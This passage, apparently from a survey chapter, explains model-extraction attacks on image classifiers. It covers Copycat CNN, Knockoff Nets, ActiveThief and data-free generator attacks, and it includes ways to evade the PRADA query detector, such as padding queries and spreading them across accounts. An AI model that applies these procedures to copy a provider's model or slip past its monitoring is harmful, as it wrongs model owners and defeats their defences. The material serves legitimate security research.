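Suppose, as a great simplification, that the target scores each image only on how strongly it shows parallel light stripes, and reports a crossing when the score exceeds 0.60. The attacker sends photographs of a zebra (0.70), a picket fence (0.63), a striped shirt (0.57) and a kitchen (0.10). The target answers "crossing" for the zebra and the fence and "no crossing" for the others. A surrogate that computes the same score and matches these answers must have a threshold between 0.57 and 0.63, so it will classify most satellite images as the target does,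 even though it was trained on none. Real networks use many such features, and unrelated images help to the extent that they vary in those features and fall on both sides of the target's decision boundaries.

Adversarial examples show that the space a network divides into classes is much larger than the part its training images occupy. From this, Correia-Silva and colleagues reasoned that if a network can operate outside its problem domain, a copy of it might also be trained on images from outside that domain.

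Random noise is a much worse choice than photographs. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried Gaussian noise and found that their surrogates couldn't learn from it. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, sent 100,000 images of uniform noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The surrogate trained on the answers agreed with the classifier on 10.62% of test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The classifier rarely assigned the noise to some of its classes, so the surrogate never learned to recognise them.

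Photographs can also leave a class with very few examples. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent 3.42 million photographs to Microsoft's service for recognising emotions in faces. The service labelled fewer than 60 of them "contempt", and the researchers dropped that class from the copy.

### Stretching a hundred images

Papernot and colleagues wanted to fool a target, not to replace it, and they assumed an attacker who has only a few suitable images and sees only hard labels. Their method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, makes altered versions of those images and asks the target about each. (It is the JBDA attack in the tests of Guo and colleagues above.)

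The attacker sends the seed images $S_0$, trains a first surrogate $F$ on the answers, and then computes how each pixel of each image affects the surrogate's output. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix $J_F(x)$, which has one row per class. The attacker takes the row for the class $c(x)$ that the target named and moves every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$, up or down according to the sign of its derivative:

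$$S_{\rho+1}=\{x+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[c(x)]) : x\in S_\rho\}\cup S_\rho.$$

Suppose an image has three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with derivatives (0.3, −1.2, 0.05) and $\lambda=0.1$. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so the new image is (0.60, 0.10, 0.90). The attacker then asks the target to label the new images, retrains the surrogate from scratch on everything collected so far, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 seeds grow to 6,400 images in six rounds.

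The method sends queries where the output is changing, because the target's answers there are most useful for training the surrogate. Accounts differ on the direction of the step. In Papernot and colleagues' formula, a positive step raises the surrogate's output for the class the target named. *PRADA* describes the step as following the gradient of the loss, which pushes the image towards the border with another class. Papernot and colleagues also found that the surrogate improved if $\lambda$ switched sign every few rounds, which explores both directions. Without the switch, the pixels eventually reach the limits of their range and the method has to clip them.

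Their main target was a handwriting classifier at MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on data its customers uploaded. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got back a network that was 94.97% accurate but that they couldn't inspect. They ran the attack with 150 digits from the MNIST test set and again with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad.

| Rounds of augmentation | Accuracy from 150 MNIST digits | Accuracy from 100 drawn digits |
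|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| 2 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| 4 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 6 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

These surrogates were poor copies but good enough for making adversarial examples. The researchers changed every pixel of the test images by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the surrogate's loss. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second. The same approach, with logistic regression as the surrogate, produced images that models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

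A more accurate surrogate did not necessarily produce adversarial examples that transferred better. On a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign (the GTSRB dataset), a surrogate built from 500 images was 60.12% accurate and two built from 1,000 images reached 71.42%, yet the less accurate surrogate's examples transferred at least as well.

Doubling becomes expensive after a few rounds. Papernot and colleagues therefore let the set double for only the first $\sigma$ rounds, and after that augmented a random selection of $\kappa$ images per round. For $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds this cuts the number of queries from $n\cdot2^{\rho}$ to

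$$n\cdot2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma).$$

For example, with 100 seeds, six rounds, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, the attacker needs 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. This reportedly did not significantly reduce the surrogate's accuracy.

### Altered copies against more real images

*PRADA* extended the method to over 100,000 queries and compared it with variants. One variant, T-RND, moves each image towards a randomly chosen class, because always stepping towards the nearest border soon produces overlapping images that add nothing new. Another, COLOR, ignores the surrogate and shifts the colours or brightness at random. Unlike the original method, both variants tune the training settings by cross-validation. All attacks began with ten real images per class. The table shows agreement with the target on the test set, averaged over the classes (a macro-averaged F-score).

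| Attack | Digits, 102,400 queries | Traffic signs, 110,880 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| T-RND | 97.9% | 47.6% |
| COLOR | 88.9% | 62.5% |

In the same experiments, training on real images alone, with 50 per class, gave 93% agreement on the digits (500 queries) and 47% on the signs (2,150 queries). The 2,150 real photographs of traffic signs worked as well as 430 photographs plus some 110,000 T-RND alterations of them. For an attacker who wants a working classifier, altered images are therefore a poor substitute for more real ones.

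Transferability, however, increased with T-RND's altered images. On the digits, 6.5% of adversarial examples made the target give one particular wrong class when the tuned surrogate was trained on the 100 real images. That share rose to 39.3% after T-RND added altered images.

*D-ADD* (2025) draws the same distinction. It excludes this family of attacks because they aim to approximate the target's borders rather than replace the target, and their copies are much less accurate than those from attacks that aim to replace it.

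### Copycat CNN

Correia-Silva and colleagues instead sent every photograph they had, with no query budget. The attacker collects a very large set of photographs, discards any labels, sends each photograph to the target, and stores it with the class the target returns. The attacker then takes a network with pre-trained weights, replaces its last layer to match the target's number of classes, and trains it for at most five passes over the stored pairs.

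The researchers tested this on three targets of their own: the crossing detector, a classifier for seven facial expressions, and a classifier for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For each task they had a smaller problem-domain set, which they enlarged with altered copies. They trained one network on the set's own labels and another on the target's labels, to see which labels produced the better network. Finally, they attacked Microsoft's emotion service. All figures are accuracies, averaged over the classes so that common ones don't dominate.

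| Task | Target | Small set, original labels | Small set, target's labels | Unrelated photos, target's labels | Unrelated photos, then small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Nine object classes | 95.3% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Crossings | 95.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Microsoft's service | 35.1% | – | 35.4% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

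Copies trained only on unrelated photographs reached 93.7% to 99.2% of the accuracy of the first three targets. The two columns for the small set compare networks trained on the same images with different labels. The target's labels gave the better network every time, by nearly eight points on the object task. Correia-Silva and colleagues conclude that copying the target's predictions, including its mistakes, may matter more than having correct labels.

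There are three reasons to discount these figures. First, ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, birds, ships and lorries, so the "unrelated" photographs were in fact related to the object classifier's task. The crossings and the facial expressions are fairer tests. Second, in every task the researchers' target and its copy had the same architecture (VGG-16) and started from weights pre-trained in the same way, on faces for the expressions and on ImageNet for the rest. *PRADA* points out that attacks of this type benefit from the correlation between the two starting points. Third, none of the targets had more than nine classes.

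The Microsoft result is the least informative. Guessing among seven classes is right about 14% of the time, and the service was right on 35.1% of the researchers' test images. The copy scored nearly the same, 34.1%, but the two could make quite different mistakes, and the paper doesn't report how often they agree.

In that experiment, labelling the 3.42 million unrelated photographs took almost four days and cost $342.07. Labelling the 65,660 face images from the problem domain took under two hours and cost $6.57, and training on them gave a slightly better copy of this target.

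### Knockoff Nets, random and adaptive

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) added a query budget and assumed that the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. The target's owner has in effect already defined the task, so if the target returns a list of 200 probabilities, the attacker can train a surrogate to produce the same list without knowing that the 137th entry stands for a species of bird.

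In the random version, the attacker draws images from a large public collection until the budget runs out, records the probabilities the target returns, and trains a pre-trained network on the images and probabilities. The targets were harder than Copycat's. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) lists classifiers for general objects (Caltech256), bird species (CUBS200), indoor scenes (Indoor67) and grades of diabetic eye disease (Diabetic5). Orekondy and colleagues report that random images from a different distribution than the target's training data produced copies that performed well, and that they made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. When they tried the earlier method of Tramèr and colleagues on their targets, it did no better than chance.

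How well the random version works depends on the task. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it matched a digit classifier almost exactly but fell far short on CIFAR-100.

The adaptive version tries to learn during the attack which images are worth sending. It needs a collection sorted into categories, such as ImageNet. The attacker draws a category, sends an image from it, trains the surrogate on the answer, and computes a reward for that category. Categories with higher rewards are drawn more often later. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), which still uses the attack as a standard test, bases the reward on the surrogate's loss, so the reward is larger when the surrogate's prediction was further from the answer. Against a bird classifier, the attack would probably shift from furniture towards animals. Orekondy and colleagues report that the adaptive version used queries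 more efficiently than random drawing, but only in certain settings.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* re-tested the Knockoff Nets attack and found that it assumes the service returns a complete list of probabilities for every query and the attacker has a complex pre-trained network to start from. The 2021 survey reports that in these tests the attack worked well even when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, provided both had started from pre-trained weights. The attacker therefore needs no prior knowledge of the particular target, but does rely on the general knowledge about images in a network someone else has trained. The queries only have to adapt that knowledge to the target's classes, which helps to explain why thousands of them can be enough.

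### ActiveThief

Choosing which examples to label is an old problem in machine learning, known as active learning, which arose because people charge for labelling. *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the ActiveThief paper, describes three settings for it. A learner may see unlabelled examples one at a time and decide immediately whether to pay for each label, choose from a pool it already holds, or make up its own examples. Papernot's augmentation makes up examples, while Knockoff Nets and ActiveThief choose from a pool.

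For a thief, the target model labels the inputs in place of a human annotator. Its labels may be wrong, but that doesn't matter because the thief wants to copy the target's predictions. The thief also has to assemble the pool of inputs without knowing what data the target was trained on, whereas an ordinary active learner usually has examples of the right kind.

ActiveThief runs as a loop:

1. The attacker sends a random first batch from the pool to the target and stores the answers.
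2. The attacker trains the surrogate from scratch on all the answers so far.
3. The surrogate, which costs nothing to query, predicts class probabilities for every image still in the pool.
4. A selection rule uses those predictions to choose the next batch, and the attacker sends it.

Pal and colleagues compared several selection rules. The uncertainty rule picks the images for which the surrogate's probabilities $\tilde y_j$ have the highest entropy,

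$$H=-\sum_j \tilde y_j\log\tilde y_j,$$

which is largest when the probabilities are equal. The K-center rule looks for variety. It measures the squared distance between the surrogate's probabilities for a candidate and for each image already chosen, and takes the candidate whose nearest neighbour is farthest away. Suppose the target has so far answered one image, to which the surrogate gives (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the attacker can afford two more.

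| Candidate | Surrogate's probabilities | Entropy | Squared distance from the answered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Q | (0.38, 0.36, 0.26) | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| R | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.39 | 1.45 |

The uncertainty rule picks Q and P, which the surrogate treats almost identically, so the second answer may add little. K-center picks R first. It then measures the distance from P and Q to R as well, and picks Q, which is still 0.41 away from the nearest input already chosen.

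A third rule, DFAL, estimates how close an image lies to one of the surrogate's borders. It uses DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples, to find a very small change that switches the surrogate's answer, and picks the images that need the least change. For a two-class linear model $f$ with a border at $f(x)=0$, the length of that change is exactly $|f(x)|/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. The attacker sends only the original images. The last rule uses DFAL to make a shortlist and K-center to choose from it, so that the chosen images are near a border and different from each other.

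The pool held 120,000 unlabeled ImageNet photographs, reduced in size. The targets classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 objects and German traffic signs, and returned only class names. Pal and colleagues gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target to isolate the effect of selection. They set aside 20% of each budget for deciding when to stop training and used 10% for the random first batch. The figures show fidelity on the target's test set.

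| Selection and queries | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10,000 | 91.64% | 63.75% | 67.72% |
| K-center, 10,000 | 95.80% | 64.20% | 70.89% |
| DFAL with K-center, 10,000 | 95.40% | 61.52% | 70.79% |
| Random, 30,000 | 97.36% | 76.82% | 83.84% |
| K-center, 30,000 | 97.95% | 78.26% | 85.93% |
| DFAL with K-center, 30,000 | 98.18% | 78.36% | 86.71% |
| The whole pool, 120,000 | 98.54% | 84.99% | 93.68% |

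The combined rule did best in 8 of the 15 comparisons on images, K-center in 5 and DFAL in 2. Random selection was never the best, but the margins were small. With 30,000 queries, the best rule beat random selection by 0.8 to 2.9 points, whereas raising the budget for random selection from 10,000 to 30,000 queries added 6 to 16 points. Some of the differences are probably noise. The uncertainty rule's score on MNIST fell from 97.43% to 96.77% when its budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000 queries, and on CIFAR-10 the combined rule did worse than random selection at the smallest budget.

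Getting soft labels (probabilities instead of just class names) improved fidelity far more than selecting inputs carefully. With 10,000 queries, soft labels raised the best selection rule's fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on the traffic signs. An attacker who gets probabilities for random photographs may well train a more faithful copy than one who chooses photographs carefully but gets only class names.

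Pal and colleagues describe the fidelity with 30,000 queries as comparable to the fidelity with the whole pool. That is fair for the digits, but on the other two tasks the fidelity with 30,000 queries is about seven points lower. Variety in the pool also mattered. The copies were consistently worse when they replaced the ImageNet photographs with images from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

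The same loop worked on text classifiers, with Wikipedia text as the pool. With 30,000 queries, the best selection rule reached 82.90% to 87.04% fidelity on two film-review classifiers and one news classifier, up to 3.7 points higher than random selection.

### What active learning can prove

For simple models, choosing queries well provably reduces the number needed, and by much more than it did for ActiveThief. Suppose a linear classifier answers "yes" when $w\cdot x+\beta>0$. An attacker who has one input with each answer can query the point halfway between them, keep the half whose ends still have different answers, and repeat. Each query halves the uncertainty about where the line between the two inputs crosses the classifier's border, so ten queries locate the crossing to about a thousandth of the original distance. Choosing points on the line at random would take on the order of a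 thousand queries for the same precision. The border is flat, so $d$ crossing points in general position determine it for a classifier with $d$ input features. The whole attack therefore takes about $d\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries for a precision of $\varepsilon$, or about 7,800 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image at a precision of a thousandth.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2020) formalised the parallel between the two fields and used recent advances in active learning to build powerful attacks. Attacks that make up their own queries suit stealing particularly well because a deployed classifier will label even meaningless images that human annotators couldn't identify.

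Guarantees of this kind hold for simple models because the attacker knows the border's shape in advance. A few points are enough to determine an entire flat border. The border of a deep network can bend anywhere, so an attacker who finds it in one place learns little about where it runs elsewhere. The worst-case network of Jagielski and colleagues, whose output is zero outside a tiny region, shows that no selection rule can work for every network.

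In practice, too, the border search fails long before the worst case. *PRADA* tested an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a digit classifier with 486,011 weights. The attack starts from random inputs and searches along lines between them for the target's border. After 102,400 queries, the copy agreed with the target on random inputs better than any other copy in the comparison. On actual digits its agreement score was 6.3%, because the attack had found the borders among images that look like static, where they are of no practical use.

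For deep networks, then, the case for a selection rule rests on experiments, and in ActiveThief's experiments the rules helped only modestly.

### Watching the queries

Most of the defences in the previous section change the target's answers. A provider can also monitor queries and cut off a customer who seems to be copying the model. The PRADA detector checks how a customer's queries relate to one another, rather than judging each query on its own.

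Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and distances between honest customers' images should too. An attacker who makes altered copies of seed images produces distances that are far more regular. If each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels changes by 0.1, the new image lies exactly $0.1\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from the old one. Thousands of such pairs create a spike in the distribution at that distance.

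For each new query, the detector takes the class that the target assigned and computes the distance to the nearest earlier query of the same class. To save memory, it keeps only earlier queries that were not too close to others. Once it has more than 100 distances for a customer, it discards outliers beyond three standard deviations and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic,

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\,x_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}.$$

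Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar x$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the expected values of an ordered sample from a normal distribution. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower otherwise. The detector raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold that the provider sets.

The table gives the number of queries each attack made before the alarm, for two targets and several thresholds.

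| Target, threshold | False alarms | Border search (Tramèr) | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

These detections are quick. The Papernot attack began with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, so the alarm came within 20 queries of the first altered image. Before that point there was nothing to detect, and the attacker kept the surrogate trained on the real images. With tuned training, that surrogate already reached 82.9% agreement on the digits, but only 32.0% on the signs.

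T-RND escaped detection at the two lower thresholds because its large steps happened to produce distances like those between real traffic signs. The highest threshold caught it, but the 0.1% false alarm rate in that row excludes honest customers whose cars photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These pictures closely resemble each other, the distances between them are far from a bell curve, and they set off many false alarms at that threshold. A provider has to tune the threshold to its customers, and *PRADA* concedes that the method may not be reliable in every deployment.

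Its researchers also considered an attacker who knows the detector and pads the attack with useless queries to restore the bell curve. They estimated that the padding would take three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself. For the Papernot attack on the digits, 1,600 useful queries would need 14,274 more. They simulated only the distances, not the images, and call the estimate a lower bound. Simple ways of making padding images, such as adding random noise to real ones, did not fool the detector.

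Attackers who send ordinary photographs are harder to detect because their queries include no altered copies. *PRADA* simulated honest customers by drawing images at random from public datasets and submitting them one after another, and it also counted images of pure noise as honest traffic. Random Knockoff Nets and Copycat CNN do almost the same thing with ImageNet, so a detector calibrated to ignore honest customers is likely to ignore these attacks too. Pal and colleagues report that ActiveThief did evade PRADA, which they also attribute to its use of natural images, even though a selection rule chose them. *PRADA*'s claim to detect all earlier attacks without false positives covers the attacks it tested, all of which used mostly or entirely synthetic inputs.

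Using several accounts would also weaken the signal. PRADA examines each customer's queries separately and needs at least 100 of them. If an attack is spread over many accounts, each one contains less evidence, and an altered image may be sent from a different account than the original that would have exposed it. A provider could pool queries across accounts, but honest traffic would then dilute the spike. Pooling would also increase the storage needed, which was already about 30 megabytes for a single customer with 6,000 traffic-sign queries.

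A provider might combine PRADA with a defence that looks for images foreign to the task, since each catches attacks that the other misses. AM, a defence of the second kind, stopped Knockoff Nets on the clothing classifier in the previous section but not JBDA, the type of attack that PRADA catches within a few queries. Neither defence has much evidence to detect when the attacker has a large collection of genuine, unaltered images that fit the task.

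## Generating inputs when the attacker has no data

An attacker may have no suitable images to send, because some models are valuable precisely because only their owner can get the images they were trained on. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of images matters when copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the classifier's answers to CIFAR-100 images, which come from the same larger collection, reached 93.5%. The best surrogate reached 66.6% with photographed house numbers (SVHN) and 37.2% with handwritten digits. The choice matters less when the task is easy. When the target classified house numbers, a surrogate trained on its answers to random noise was over 84% accurate.

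For harder tasks, the attacker can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, and send those images to the target.

### A game between generator and surrogate

The attacker feeds random numbers $r$ to the generator $G$, sends the image $G(r)$ to the target $f$, and runs the surrogate $\hat f$ on the same image. A loss $L$ measures how far apart the two answers are. Training adjusts the surrogate to make $L$ smaller and the generator to make it larger:

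$$\min_{\hat f}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[L\big(f(G(r)),\,\hat f(G(r))\big)\Big].$$

Once the surrogate matches the target on one kind of image, that kind no longer raises the loss, so training pushes the generator towards images on which the two models still disagree. The images needn't be recognisable to a person.

The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The real images in a GAN stay the same, so its generator has a fixed goal, whereas this generator's goal changes whenever the surrogate improves.

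The choice of loss turned out to matter a great deal. Truong and colleagues first considered the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual loss in distillation, but its gradient with respect to the image shrinks as the surrogate approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. They replaced it with the sum of absolute differences between the target's logits $v_i$ and the surrogate's logits $z_i$. The service returns only probabilities $p_i$, so the attacker has to recover the logits first:

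$$L=\sum_{i=1}^K|v_i-z_i|,\qquad v_i\approx\log p_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\log p_j.$$

This works because $\log p_i$ equals $v_i$ minus a constant that is the same for every class, and the logits of the networks tested average almost exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, the new loss raised the surrogate's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%. With uncorrected logarithms, the surrogate reached only 73.2%.

### Estimating a gradient through the target

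Updating the surrogate is ordinary training, since the target's answer is just a fixed label. The generator is harder to update. The attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each of the generator's weights $\theta_G$, and by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_G}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta_G},\qquad x=G(r).$$

The second factor involves only the generator, so the attacker can compute it. The first depends on how the target's answer changes with each pixel, and computing that requires the target's weights.

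Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, and Truong and colleagues both estimate the first factor by sending the target pairs of nearly identical images. This is zeroth-order gradient estimation, meaning that it uses only the values of a function and never its derivatives. For an image of $d$ numbers, the attacker picks $m$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, moves the image a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ along each, and computes

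$$\hat\nabla_xL=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m d\;\frac{L(x+\varepsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}\;u_i.$$

Suppose an image has $d=2$ pixels and the true gradient is (2, −1). A step of 0.001 along (1, 0) raises the loss by 0.002, so the slope is 2 and the estimate is $2\cdot2\cdot(1,0)=(4,0)$. A step along (0, 1) gives (0, −2). Both estimates are poor, but their average is exactly (2, −1). The factor $d$ is needed because each direction reveals only one of the $d$ components.

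The attacker could apply the same method directly to the generator's weights, but there are millions of them. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so a given number of random directions covers that space much better.

A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with the cosine of the angle between them typically around $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.02$. Truong and colleagues found that this is enough, provided the estimate points uphill. When they reversed its sign at random half the time, the surrogate never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

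### What the estimate costs

Each image in a generator step takes $m+1$ queries, one for the original and one for each of the $m$ directions. With one direction and a batch of 256 images, a generator step takes 512 queries. Truong and colleagues followed each generator step with five surrogate steps of 256 queries each, so a full round took 1,792 queries. Their budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,200 rounds. Roughly 14.3 million of those queries train the surrogate, and 5.7 million estimate gradients for the generator.

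Using more directions improves each estimate but leaves fewer queries for the surrogate. With ten directions, 31% of the query budget goes to training the surrogate, compared with 71% with one. The surrogate needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% on CIFAR-10 with either one or three directions, and 20 million with ten.

MAZE uses batches of 128 images, ten directions and five surrogate steps, for a total of $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries per round. It also retrains the surrogate on stored answers from earlier rounds, which requires no extra queries and improved accuracy by 7.3% on average. Kariyappa and colleagues disagree with Truong and colleagues about using a single direction. In tests by Kariyappa's group, it hurt the surrogate on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, although it helped on easier tasks.

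They also gave the generator the true gradient, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to measure how much accuracy the estimate loses. With budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, depending on the task, the surrogate improved by 3.8% on average. At 30 million, the difference was negligible.

### How close the copies came

Kariyappa and colleagues compared MAZE, using 30 million queries, with three other methods. KnockoffNets sends real images from another dataset, JBDA alters 100 real seed images, and the third method sends random noise. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

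| Task | Target | MAZE | KnockoffNets | JBDA | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.04 | 82.90 | 47.26 | 62.65 | 37.59 |
| SVHN | 95.25 | 94.32 | 92.77 | 17.16 | 77.68 |
| Traffic signs | 97.43 | 88.31 | 89.86 | 12.80 | 18.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26 | 89.85 | 82.56 | 25.11 | 10.00 |

MAZE did best on three of the four tasks, but it used at least 500 times as many queries as KnockoffNets, which sent only the 50,000 or 60,000 training images of one public dataset. MAZE's widest lead was on Fashion-MNIST, where KnockoffNets used only pictures of digits to steal a clothing classifier.

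Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries and 89.9% with 30 million, and 95.2% on SVHN with 2 million. Their reproduction of MAZE on CIFAR-10 reached at most 45.6%, about half of what Kariyappa and colleagues had reported for a somewhat different target. Kariyappa and colleagues had declined to share their code, so it is hard to say whether the method or the reproduction was at fault.

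Truong and colleagues also report that accuracy seems sensitive to the training settings, and that their query budgets leave out the queries spent on tuning those settings. An attacker with no data also lacks real test images on which to compare settings.

### Attacks that see only class names

Finite differences work badly when the target returns only a hard label. Moving an image by 0.001 almost never changes the label, so the estimate usually contains no information about the target. An early hard-label method, ZSDB3KD, avoided this problem but used 4 billion queries, and its CIFAR-10 surrogate was only 50.18% accurate.

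Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, cut the budget to 8 million with an attack called DFMS-HL. They dropped the disagreement objective and trained the generator with two other losses. One comes from a discriminator, as in a GAN, and keeps the images close to a set of example images. The other spreads them over the classes. If $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the surrogate gives to class $j$ over a batch, this loss is

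$$\sum_{j=1}^K\alpha_j\log\alpha_j,$$

which is lowest when all classes are equally common. Both losses use only the attacker's own networks, so a generator step takes no queries. The second loss alone added about six points of accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues drew 50,000 example images of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. With these images, the surrogate reached 85.92% accuracy, compared with 93.83% for the target.

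Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, kept the disagreement objective but took the target out of the generator's update. They train two surrogates, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$, on the target's answers, and train the generator to make images on which the surrogates disagree with each other. The attacker owns both networks and can compute the gradient exactly. The triangle inequality connects this to the original goal:

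$$\|\hat f_1(x)-\hat f_2(x)\|\le\|\hat f_1(x)-f(x)\|+\|\hat f_2(x)-f(x)\|.$$

If the two surrogates' answers are 0.6 apart, at least one of them is 0.3 or more from the target's. But when both surrogates make the same mistake, they agree, so training doesn't push the generator towards images that would reveal the mistake.

Without finite differences, the attack needs five-sevenths as many queries as Truong and colleagues' method (DFME) for the same number of training steps. The next table compares the two methods' accuracies, in per cent, with 20 million queries for the CIFAR tasks and 2 million for the others. Beetham and colleagues averaged the answers of their two surrogates.

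| Task | Target | DFME, soft | Two surrogates, soft | DFME, hard | Two surrogates, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66 | 99.15 | 99.36 | 97.85 | 99.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.84 | 85.17 | 91.17 | 48.91 | 80.53 |
| Traffic signs | 97.21 | 96.35 | 96.40 | 85.69 | 93.20 |
| SVHN | 96.20 | 95.33 | 95.72 | 93.87 | 95.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 88.10 | 91.34 | 68.40 | 78.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.99 | 26.46 | 45.32 | 6.91 | 9.77 |

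The second surrogate helps most with hard labels or difficult tasks, but neither method works well with 100 classes. Beetham and colleagues attribute this to the generator's loss, which rewards confusing images without spreading them across the classes. DFMS-HL does spread them, but in their tests it reached 35.78% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, less than half the target's accuracy.

The two approaches combine well. Beetham and colleagues took a DFMS-HL surrogate for CIFAR-10, trained it further with their own method for a million queries, and raised its accuracy from 79.61% to 85.06%. (Sanyal and colleagues had reported 84.51% for their DFMS-HL attack on a target of the same kind, so their result also proved hard to reproduce in full.) The attack also works if the attacker doesn't know how many classes there are. The surrogate's last layer grows each time the target returns a new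 class, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.72% to 74.95%.

These copies are more useful for preparing attacks on the target than their accuracy suggests. Beetham and colleagues used a standard multi-step method to make adversarial examples for CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 3/255. Examples made on their soft-label surrogate succeeded against the target 91.04% of the time, and those made on their hard-label surrogate succeeded 62.21% of the time. Examples made on a separate network trained on the target's own training data succeeded only 55.01% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the millions of target answers used to train each surrogate, which bring its gradients closer to the target's.

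### Saving queries with better generators

A generator trained from scratch produces noise at first, so the attacker wastes queries getting the target's outputs on it. More recent work tries to avoid this.

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) observe that many generators produce images that the surrogate already classifies with high confidence, so the surrogate learns little from the target's answers. Their hard-label method adds two losses that place images close to the target's decision boundary and distribute them evenly across classes.

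Other researchers use diffusion models, image generators that begin with noise and remove it step by step. A pre-trained one can make realistic pictures before the attacker sends any queries. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker first trains the surrogate on labelled synthetic images, without involving the target, and then fine-tunes it with a limited number of queries. The paper argues that few queries should be enough because pre-training brings the surrogate's weights close to the target's. That seems too strong, since networks with identical behaviour can have very different weights, and the attack only needs the two networks to behave alike.

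In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) search a diffusion model's internal codes for useful images using Bayesian optimisation, a technique designed for functions that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. With just 2,000 queries, their surrogate agreed with an SVHN target on 52.1% of inputs, and they report beating the best GAN-based attacks by over 16%.

That is a tiny budget for this literature, but the copy is still poor. Jagielski and colleagues needed only 250 real SVHN training images to train a surrogate with 79.25% accuracy. Using a diffusion model avoids the worst of the early waste, but this evidence suggests that its images are far less useful than real ones from the right source.

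### What "data-free" leaves out

A diffusion model has learned from a huge number of photographs, so an attacker who uses one isn't really working without data. Oliynyk and colleagues found two meanings of "data-free" in the literature. In the strict sense, the attack uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, the surrogate trains on no real images, but the generator may have been trained on them.

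They point out that an attacker who has real photographs for training a generator could send those photographs to the target instead, so the two approaches need the same data. They still class the looser kind as data-free because attacks that never send real images often use public pre-trained generators and so depend on real data anyway.

Sanyal and colleagues measured the effect of this distinction by running DFMS-HL with different sets of example images for the discriminator, always against ResNet-18 targets trained on CIFAR-10.

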